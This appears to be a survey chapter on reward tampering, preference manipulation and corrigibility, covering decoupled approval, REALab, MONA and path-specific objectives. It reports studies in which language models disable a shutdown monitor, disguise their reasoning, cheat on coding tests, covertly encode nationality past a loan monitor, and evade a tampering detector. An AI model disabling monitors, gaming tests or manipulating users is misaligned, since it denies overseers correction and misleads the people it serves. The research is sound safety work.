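To plan for correction, and even seek it out, an agent has to treat its goal as something to discover. In what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the reward depends on a fixed, hidden parameter Θ*, which stands for what the user really wants. The user's words and actions are evidence about Θ*. The agent can influence this evidence but not Θ* itself, so it can't get more reward by making the user want something easier. In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible.

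A direct learner has to predict, for each plan, what it would learn about Θ* along the way and how it would then evaluate the result. The paper warns that a programmer can easily make the mistake of having the agent form its best guess about Θ* from the data so far and score all its plans with that guess. This produces a TI-ignoring agent, which has no incentive to ask questions.

Learning from people doesn't by itself prevent manipulation, because the agent may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. A child who adopts the goal of becoming a banker will get a reward of 10, and one who adopts the goal of becoming a doctor will get 1. How far the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents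 would say:

| What the child knows | What the child can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Choose the career by choosing the parent | Riggable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Only find out the answer | Uninfluenceable |

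Learning is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent discovers and doesn't create. Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, and let μ range over the possible environments. The definition requires that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

An action can change h, and through it the agent's beliefs about μ, but not which environment the agent is in. Unriggable learning is a weaker property, requiring only that the reward function the agent expects to end up with, on average, is the same whatever policy it follows.

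The weaker property still allows strange behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

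Riggable learning is worse because it can lead an agent to take an action that is certain to lower its reward under every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning never leads an agent to sacrifice reward in this way, and that any riggable process would do so after some relabelling of its reward functions.

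### What a person would have wanted

Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent pursue the goal that the process would have produced if the agent had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the function itself. If it is told to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write one, but doing so doesn't affect its goal.

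The method needs a safe policy, such as staying switched off or showing posts chronologically. To judge a plan, the agent predicts what will happen and infers from this what the user is like. It then works out what that user would have wanted under the safe policy, and scores the states the plan leads to by those preferences. A recommender's later feed would score well if it suited the tastes the user would have developed with a chronological feed. Unlike current-reward optimization, this method allows for changes of taste that would have happened anyway.

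*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the idea to a robot at a concert venue. The robot is supposed to give wristbands only to people who look old enough to drink, but it later earns reward by selling drinks to anyone with a wristband, so it gives everybody one. The remedy is to reward each sale according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identity card. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

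Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a grid version of the career example. The agent starts between a pile of money and a stethoscope, one step from the father and two from the mother, and each move reduces its reward by 0.1. Under their safe policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct goal. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it gives each goal a weight of one half.

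| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward as it counts it | Its reward by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
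| They agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but makes the trip anyway, because its goal changes only when it hears her say it. In the second row, it knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids both. A chatbot that learned its goals this way might avoid asking a user whether they want to cut down on screen time.

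### What the agent can still gain

Under both direct and counterfactual learning, the agent still has an incentive to influence people. Everitt and colleagues prove only that, under assumptions much like the earlier three, the remaining incentive is to make the person's feedback more informative. For a direct learner, this means more informative about what the user really wants, and for a counterfactual agent, about what the user would have wanted.

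Seeking more information is often welcome, since we want an assistant to ask when it is unsure. But an agent could also get information by interrogating someone against their will. The proof doesn't rule this out, because an agent that extracts an honest answer by force has not steered the answer. The agent counts the interrogation against its plan only to the extent that it already believes the user's goals include being left alone.

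Direct learning also depends heavily on the agent's model of how people give feedback. The agent never observes Θ*, so it can't check this model against the truth, and the designers have to supply it. In an invented example, half of users want rocks and half want diamonds. An open question gets the right answer 80% of the time. The leading question "You want rocks, don't you?" gets a yes from everybody, but the designers' model treats the reply as 95% reliable. The agent therefore asks the leading question, hears yes, and becomes 95% sure that the user wants rocks, though only half of users do.

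This agent chose the leading question because, according to its model, that was the better way to find out, not because it was trying to arrive at rocks. Its learning is uninfluenceable within the model, but in reality its choice of question determines the answer. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a form of direct learning, can derive a model of feedback by assuming that users pursue their goals roughly rationally. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption needn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted.

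The counterfactual method removes the need to specify this model by hand if the agent can learn how people's wants develop and the same causal processes would operate under the safe policy. The prediction still has to be accurate, but nobody can observe the tastes a user would have had with a different feed.

### Accepting corrections

An agent that learns in either way may ignore a real correction. A direct learner disregards feedback that is uninformative according to its model. This protects it from mistaken feedback, but also leads it to ignore correct feedback when the model is wrong. A counterfactual agent can disregard a correction that people would not have made under the safe policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that their method doesn't suit designers who want people to have actual control over an agent, because the agent's reward depends on an imagined event. Armstrong and colleagues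 add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns its goal through a process it cannot influence, but ignores possible changes to the process itself, as a TI-ignoring agent ignores changes to its reward function. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

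Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers another way to make an agent accept corrections. The agent gets the option of refusing any update at no cost. Its new goal then scores each action as if it had refused, and adds a small bonus δ if it accepts:

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a \text{ with refusal}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts}]$$

Q is the total reward that the agent predicts under its original goal, and the agent looks no further ahead than this one score. Hudson's illustration is an agent that might receive a shutdown request on its way to a target, and that could make a detour to press a button disabling such requests. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the scores look like this:

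| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The detour is the worse option because the agent could have refused the request without losing any reward. Since the bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives, the agent also has no reason to provoke one.

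Hudson also described such a goal to three language models in a prompt. Their coding tasks could be passed only by cheating on the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time under the ordinary goal of passing the tests and 1% of the time under the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. But they still cheated in about 92% of cases, much as before, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. A recommender with a transformed goal of maximizing clicks would accept a correction, but until one came it would have the same reasons as before to change its users' opinions.

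Hudson also notes that the transformation discourages the agent from preventing updates only if preventing them takes effort. This gap matters for systems that talk to people. Pressing a button takes extra steps, but a chatbot could add a reassuring sentence to its reply with almost no effort, and that sentence might persuade its user that nothing needs correcting.

### When preferences change what people do

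All the proofs by Everitt and colleagues about changeable rewards need the private assumption, which is plausible for a few numbers in a computer's memory but false for people. Someone whose tastes change will buy different things and see different friends, so a diagram of a person needs an arrow from the parameter to the next state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this influence by making the next state depend on the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as well as the agent's action.

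The calm and outrage example shows the effect the extra arrow can have. Suppose moderate users come back to the app once, extreme users come back three times, and the recommender scores each visit at 0.2 clicks, the rate for today's moderate user.

| Post | Clicks now | Later visits | Later clicks, by today's opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

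The recommender shows outrage again, although it never uses the changed opinion to score anything. The post changes the user's opinion, which changes how often they visit and therefore the reward. With these click rates, outrage earns more reward whenever extreme users come back more than 1.5 times as often as moderate ones. Ignoring time inconsistency doesn't prevent this, because the causal path runs through the user's later decisions rather than the recommender's.

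Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in a cooking game, where a person and a robot share a kitchen. The person cares about the score and about delivering finished dishes, but comes to enjoy whatever they do. The robot serves the person's initial preferences, as a TI-ignoring agent does when it plans at its first step. This objective is meant to make the robot indifferent to the person's later preferences, but it gives the robot an incentive to keep those preferences from changing. If the person carried an onion to a pot even once, they would come to like handling onions and would deliver fewer dishes, so the robot has an incentive to block them, even when using the onion would raise the score.

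Direct learning has the same problem, because its proof assumes that a user's feedback doesn't affect the world. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the feedback consists of the person's own actions, and Everitt and colleagues' 2019 diagram of this framework includes an arrow from each human action to the next state. The agent could therefore gain by influencing what the person does, apart from what it learns by watching.

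People's preferences can also violate the state-based assumption, because many people care about what they will want later. For example, a smoker may wish to stop craving cigarettes. An assistant that judges the future by this smoker's present preferences has an incentive to change the later ones, and the smoker would be glad of it. A later section discusses whether present preferences deserve this authority.

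Even where the assumptions hold, preferences can change as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and as a result he comes to wish he had never started. The change in his preferences adds nothing to the assistant's reward, so the assistant need not have an instrumental control incentive on them, but every optimal plan causes the change.

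One way to repair the recommender is to fix more than the opinion, by also counting only the visits the user would have made with their opinion unchanged. Outrage would then earn 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and lose to the calm post again. Path-specific objectives, covered in a later section, generalize this approach. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a designer can always make an agent indifferent to chosen parts of the world by editing the diagram it plans with. Deleting every utility node would do this, but the agent would no longer pursue anything. The hard part is keeping the agent useful. A recommender that ignored every visit gained through changed opinions would also ignore every visit lost through them, including visits lost when users came to distrust the app and stopped opening it.

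## Asking approval for an action that was not taken: decoupled approval

Current-reward optimization protects a person's later preferences only if the designers can predict how the person, as they are today, would judge the future. Decoupled approval doesn't require this prediction. The system still asks the person it may be influencing for feedback, but about an action it chose separately from the one it took.

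*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces the method with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could therefore gain by making the user easier to please.

### Two draws from one policy

A reward measures how good things are now, while approval measures how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. A system that learns from approval can therefore choose the action that earns the most approval at each step and ignore all later feedback. Researchers call this myopic optimization. The system then gains nothing by manipulating a user now to get better ratings later. But an action can still affect its own rating if it changes the user before they rate it.

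Uesato and colleagues have the system draw two actions independently from its current policy. It takes action a, asks the person about action b, and learns only from the answer about b. The answer can come after a has already had its effect, so the system doesn't have to wait at each step, as it would if the person judged every action in advance.

In the policy-gradient form of the method, training adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly. In state s, the update is

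$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \times (\text{observed approval of } b) \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)$$

Here α is the step size. The last factor, called the score, is the direction in which to move θ to make b more likely, so the more approval b gets, the more the update raises its probability. If b were always the same action as a, this would be ordinary learning from approval.

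### Why the tampering cancels

Suppose that taking action a adds C(a) to whatever approval the person gives. If δ(s, b) is their true approval of b, the observed approval is δ(s, b) + C(a). Because the system draws a and b independently, the average update splits into two parts:

$$E[(\delta(s,b) + C(a))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)] + E[C(a)] \times E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)]$$

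The average score at the end is zero under any policy, because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1:

$$E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid s)] = \sum_b \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(b \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The tampering term therefore vanishes, however large C(a) is, and the average update is the same as it would be if tampering were impossible. In ordinary training, the action taken is also the action evaluated, so the average of C(a) times the score of a doesn't factor into a product of averages, and actions with a large C(a) become more likely.

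The exact condition in the paper is that tampering must be additive and query-independent. If d is the feedback the person would give without interference and s′ is the state after the action taken, the system must observe

$$c(s', b, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

where $c_{s'}$ is a fixed number for each state. The shift may depend on anything the action has done to the world, including to the person, but not on which action the system asks about. The paper also assumes that the person's approval is accurate, so that choosing the most approved action at each step gives the best long-run results.

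In an illustrative example, an assistant reports honestly on its work half the time and sends a manipulative report that charms its user the other half. The honest report has a true approval of 1 and no effect on the user's mood (C = 0). The manipulative report has a true approval of 0, but the charmed user adds 2 points to any answer (C = 2). A single parameter, the logit of the manipulative report, controls how likely that report is. The parameter's score is +0.5 when the system asks about the manipulative report and −0.5 when it asks about the honest one.

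| Report sent | Report asked about | Observed approval | Push on the manipulative logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest | honest | 1 | −0.5 |
| honest | manipulative | 0 | 0 |
| manipulative | honest | 3 | −1.5 |
| manipulative | manipulative | 2 | +1.0 |

Ordinary training produces only the top and bottom rows, which average +0.25, so the assistant learns to manipulate. Decoupled training produces all four rows equally often, and they average −0.25, so the assistant learns to be honest. The user never penalizes the manipulation and doesn't have to notice it for this to work. The bottom row still rewards manipulation, so decoupled training favors honesty only on average over many questions.

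*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) later treated decoupled approval as one case of a more general method, which the next section covers.

### A correction for Q-learning

In the Q-learning form, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, b) of the approval for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After asking about b it makes the update

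$$Q(s,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,b) + \alpha \times (\text{observed approval of } b), \quad \text{where } \alpha = \frac{\alpha_0}{M(s)\,\pi(b \mid s)}$$

M(s) counts the visits to state s, α₀ is a constant, and π(b | s) is the probability of asking about b. Dividing by this probability gives larger updates to actions that the system rarely asks about. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under the same condition on tampering, the differences between the estimates converge to the differences in true approval. The system therefore comes to prefer the right action, even if tampering has raised all its estimates together.

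Without the division, independent draws are not enough to prevent tampering. The paper shows this with two actions. One has a true approval of 1, and the other, tampering, has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the observed feedback. While the estimate for tampering is higher, the system is likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering. Most of the extra points are then credited to tampering, so its estimate stays high. With the division, the method favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates. Without the division it did so in 15 runs, and without decoupling it did so in none.

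A causal influence diagram can miss this failure. In a one-step diagram with the question as the decision, no path leads from the question to the added 10 points, so by the graphical criterion there is no incentive to tamper. The link comes from the policy, which changes during training and influences both the action and the question. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse the learning algorithm itself instead of assuming that it maximizes some known utility.

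### When manipulation changes what the person prefers

A charmed user who approves of everything a little more meets the condition, but a user whose preferences have changed does not. Suppose the manipulative report doesn't affect the user's mood but persuades them that such reports are good, which adds 3 points to their approval of manipulative reports only. In the table, the third row's observed approval becomes 1 and the fourth row's becomes 3. The four pushes are now −0.5, 0, −0.5 and +1.5, which average +0.125, so decoupled training teaches the assistant to manipulate.

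Uesato and colleagues call these self-aggrandizing actions, since they raise the feedback on questions about themselves. They consider their own condition too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method could still work if such actions are rare enough. The example bears this out. If the assistant manipulates with probability p, the average push on the manipulative logit is

$$p(1-p)(3p-1)$$

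which is positive only when p is above one third. An assistant that began by manipulating 10% of the time would learn to do it less. Ordinary training would reinforce manipulation from any starting point, because a manipulative report would always earn 3 and an honest one 1.

That protection depends on the effect of a manipulative report wearing off before the next question. If a single manipulative report changes a user permanently, and the assistant sends one 10% of the time, then about 34% of users have changed after four reports (1 − 0.9⁴). From then on, the average answer favours manipulation, even when the report just sent was honest. A recommender may cause lasting changes in preference, and decoupling alone is a weak defence against them.

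Chatbots face a further difficulty because a user has to read a reply to rate it, whereas an assistant can describe an email without sending it. Asking about a reply therefore changes the user's beliefs just as giving the reply would. In the earlier example of the failed flight booking, a false belief that the flight is booked adds 5 points to either reply, and the honest reply is worth one point more whatever the user believes. The condition therefore seems to hold, and decoupled training should favour honesty. But a user who reads the honest report learns that the booking failed, so asking about that report earns 5, while asking about the false claim earns 9 from anyone who believes it.

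Decoupling also makes the person's job harder. Uesato and colleagues point out that the person has to imagine the consequences of an action that was not taken, whereas with ordinary feedback they can look at the result.

### Tests in REALab

Testing the method requires an environment in which an agent can interfere with its own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D environment where all feedback passes through physical objects. In the main version, the distance between two blocks represents a number. A feedback provider sets the number by placing one block, and the agent then reads it. If the agent picks up or pushes a block, it will read a different number. The blocks stand for the user of a personal assistant, and moving them stands for corrupting the user's preferences or answers.

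Uesato and colleagues mainly used a task in which an agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then stands on a sensor to unlock a door and takes a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. A neural network, taken from an agent that had learned the task with secure rewards, stood in for the person giving approval. Its feedback did not discourage moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

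| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
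| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and myopic optimization. The agents that learned from approval without decoupling mostly gathered apples, but grabbed blocks along their route. Decoupling prevented much of this. With policy gradients, it reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from the blocks. Each figure averages only two training runs, but tampering rates for the approval agents differed by less than 3% between runs. The difference between 13.4 and 13.7 points is too small to mean much.

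Detecting and punishing manipulation is a risky alternative to decoupled approval. The tampering detector caught all the tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against the detector learned to shift both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In another test, on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's own score every time, while approval without decoupling did so in 35% of problems. On a second REALab task, where the approver had learned to avoid tampering, every approval agent tampered in 3% of episodes or fewer, and decoupling made no clear difference. Decoupling seems to matter most when the person giving approval can't recognize manipulation.

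These experiments involved no people, and REALab's blocks are an easy case because nothing there resembles a user who comes to prefer manipulation. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the condition doesn't hold exactly in REALab, but moving the base block adds the same amount to any number the provider writes.

### MONA: approval without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept approval and myopic optimization but dropped the separate question. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximizes

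$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must judge from foresight, without seeing what the action leads to. A recommender trained this way would add the clicks on the current post to an overseer's forecast of what the post will do for the user. It would get no credit for the later clicks of users it had made extreme, unless the overseer had foreseen them and approved.

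MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues apply the graphical criterion to MONA's diagram and find no instrumental control incentive on later states, because no path runs from an action through those states to anything the objective counts. Paths do run through the current state and the approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent may therefore still gain by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well, and that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering its user within a single reply. The undecoupled approval agents in REALab had much the same weakness.

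The experiments covered three settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, in tasks with two steps.

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model scored lower on the same rewards, but its programs did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

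In the loan task, the model summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored roughly 0.4. Ordinary training scored well above that while almost never triggering the monitor, because the model had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with identical finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not.

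The remaining setting is a small grid called Camera Dropbox, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the policy learned to stop. This suggests that MONA works by changing the agent's incentives, and not merely by keeping it from discovering the trick.

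Even so, Farquhar and colleagues offer no guarantee against multi-step hacks. The first step of a hack may earn approval for other reasons, and the agent can then exploit the position it has reached.

### The price of foresight

A MONA agent forgoes good plans as well as bad ones if the overseer can't see why they would work. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would probably have marked it down. A MONA agent can still do at least as well as an expert if its approval is based on the expected results of that expert's play. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most of their reward hacking. They intended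 it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

Letting the overseer see outcomes would recover some of the lost performance, but it can also bring back the hacking. In one version of the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a separate model that was not learning and used the success of its decision as the approval. The summarizing model soon learned to write in a tone that steered the other model's decision, and nationality again affected who got a loan.

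A person could easily be in the position of that second model. Suppose a company approves of a chatbot's advice according to how satisfied the user says they are a month later. The chatbot can then gain from any influence on the user that lasts a month, even though it optimizes only one step at a time. Other researchers have proposed showing raters the simulated results of a chatbot's advice to prevent flattery. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to keep basing approval on foresight and address flattery in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools. Judging by foresight leaves more room for a reply that merely sounds good, while judging by results gives the chatbot more opportunity to change the person who reports them. Which risk is greater for a given product depends on whether its users are easier to fool about a reply or to change over time.

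In the Camera Dropbox result, approval was perfect because it was computed from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The best of these runs had no camera-blocking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the configurations had a single run. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of camera-blocking may reflect poor training more than safe approval. Longer runs could produce either competent behaviour or renewed hacking.

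Heath also suggests trying MONA on recommenders that gradually shift their users' preferences. MONA's short horizon suits that problem, but the company would still need a source of approval that tracks what is good for users, not just what engages them.

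## Counting only some causal paths: path-specific objectives

Decoupled approval and MONA change how a system gets its feedback. Designers can instead change which effects of an action count towards the system's objective. A recommender could get credit for the clicks a post attracts by its own appeal, but not for those it attracts by changing the user's opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues develop this idea for any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end.

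### Delicate state

The paper divides the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Designers can write a sensible reward for robust state, such as a video service's bandwidth use. State is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm deliberately).

A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be impossible to rank them, or wrong to build a ranking into a machine. Other things are subtle for different reasons. A trading firm could easily write a reward for moving a market price, but the law may forbid it. If Z is the program that computes the reward, designers can write a penalty for changing it, but the changed program may no longer apply the penalty.

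Removing the incentive to control delicate state makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart with the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to sway them in many directions.

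### The path-specific effect

Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect starts with an action a, a default action ā, and the causal paths that should count. Inputs that reach a variable along the chosen paths take the values they would have after a, and its other inputs keep the values they would have after ā. The path-specific effect of a is the resulting utility minus the utility of ā. An agent with a path-specific objective picks the action with the largest average effect.

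To protect delicate state, designers leave out every arrow that runs into Z from an action or from the robust state. Up to a constant, the score of an action is then

$$U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

where π is the policy that the agent expects to follow later. This is the utility if the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as it would have after ā. The test for an instrumental control incentive used the same kind of nested counterfactual to find out whether an agent gains through a variable. Here the counterfactual is itself the objective.

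In the calm and outrage example, suppose the calm post is the default. A moderate user who sees it stays moderate, so the company rewards the recommender for the clicks that the user's original opinions would produce. The scores are then the same as under current-reward optimization (0.7 for calm and 0.6 for outrage), so the recommender picks the calm post.

### Why the incentive disappears

With the arrows from actions and robust state removed, the only arrow into tomorrow's delicate state, Z, comes from today's delicate state. No directed path then runs from an action to Z, so by the graphical criterion the remaining diagram permits no instrumental control incentive on Z at any time.

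The second step is to show that this is the right diagram to examine. By Pearl's definition, the path-specific effect of an action equals its total effect in a modified model, where every function that took Z as an input takes $Z_{\bar a}$ instead. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real world is therefore optimal for ordinary utility in the modified model. An agent's incentives depend on the model in which it maximizes utility, so we have to look for them in the modified model.

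This argument doesn't need current-reward optimization's private assumption, which fails when changes in people's tastes affect what they do. The modified model replaces Z wherever it appears, including in the functions for the robust state, so the extra visits that extreme users make no longer count either.

### Three ways to fill in the person

To compute the score, designers need a value for the opinions the user would have had. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources:

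| Method | Opinions used to score the later feed | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | Those the user would develop under a trusted policy, such as a chronological feed | A simulation of the whole system |
| Assumed drift | Today's opinions, adjusted by a rule for how opinions usually change | Knowledge of the usual drift |
| Frozen value | Today's opinions | A record of them, and little change expected |

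They consider the baseline policy the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics for when designers can't simulate what would have happened. In every case, the value must not depend on the action under evaluation or on anything that action affects, because such a dependence would restore the path.

Several earlier designs fit into this table. Current-reward optimization freezes the reward parameter, while counterfactual learning uses a baseline policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own current policy, sampled a second time, as its baseline. Farquhar and colleagues warn that standard convergence results apply only if the baseline doesn't depend on the current policy. This is consistent with what Uesato and colleagues found with Q-learning, where independent draws alone often failed to stop tampering.

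The choice of default can determine what the agent does. In the first example of political and apolitical posts, suppose the default is apolitical. A political post then scores 2.6 clicks and an apolitical one 3, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. If the default is political, a political post scores 3.8, so the recommender shows political posts and polarizes every swayable user. The recommender has no incentive to change opinions in either case. A company that used its existing feed as the default could therefore continue the harm the feed already does.

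### A frozen model of the user

Everitt and colleagues proposed a version for recommenders in *Agent Incentives*. The company trains a model of the user's preferences separately and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like, but it has no such incentive on the user's later opinions.

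The model must predict what the original user would click. If the company trains it on clicks from users who had already read a series of posts, its predictions may include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

Even a frozen model might not be enough if the company builds it from past users' clicks, because it then shares the weakness of the learned score predictor discussed earlier. On one plausible reading, according to Kenton and colleagues, the recommender still adapts its behaviour to how it can influence people.

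Carey describes an alternative that rewards the clicks users would give if a baseline policy had first shown them inert posts, which don't change anyone's preferences.

A company that freezes the value also has to decide how often to update it. If it never does, the recommender will keep serving tastes the user has outgrown. If it updates the value before every decision, any change the recommender causes by accident becomes the new standard.

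### Barging past a person

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows what updating does. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It receives a reward of 1 for going the long way and 10 for going the short way, but a person blocks the short way, and the agent can take it only by pushing them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

The path-specific agent scores each plan as if the person will stay where they are. While the person is on the path, the short way achieves nothing under this assumption, so the agent goes the long way. The researchers also tested an agent that moves at random one time in ten and may therefore push the person by mistake. They judged the results with a second reward that subtracts 11 for barging and that no agent was trained on.

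| Agent | What it does | Reward received | Reward with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random moves | Takes the long way unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 on average | 0.9 on average |

Farquhar and colleagues regard the last agent's flexibility as a strength, because the agent responds to the world as it is. But here the agent also benefits from an accident it caused, and its objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river. Similarly, a recommender that accidentally made a user's opinions extreme would go on to serve those opinions.

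### Incentives that training can reveal

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper studies systems that change their own future inputs, as a recommender does when it changes its users or drives some of them away. An incentive to do this may be present but hidden, meaning that the system doesn't learn to act on it. For instance, a recommender rewarded only for the accuracy of its current prediction doesn't learn that changing its users today would make them easier to predict tomorrow.

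A change in the training method can reveal the incentive. In population-based training, developers train many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that has made its users more predictable will score better at the next comparison, so selection can favour it.

Krueger and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game in which cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 points and raises its next reward by 1 point. Agents trained to maximize only their current reward should never cooperate, and those with plain training almost never did. With population-based training and large populations, many learned to cooperate, though the reward function was the same. In the recommender simulation, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60%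 accuracy, it changed them more than plain training did at the same accuracy.

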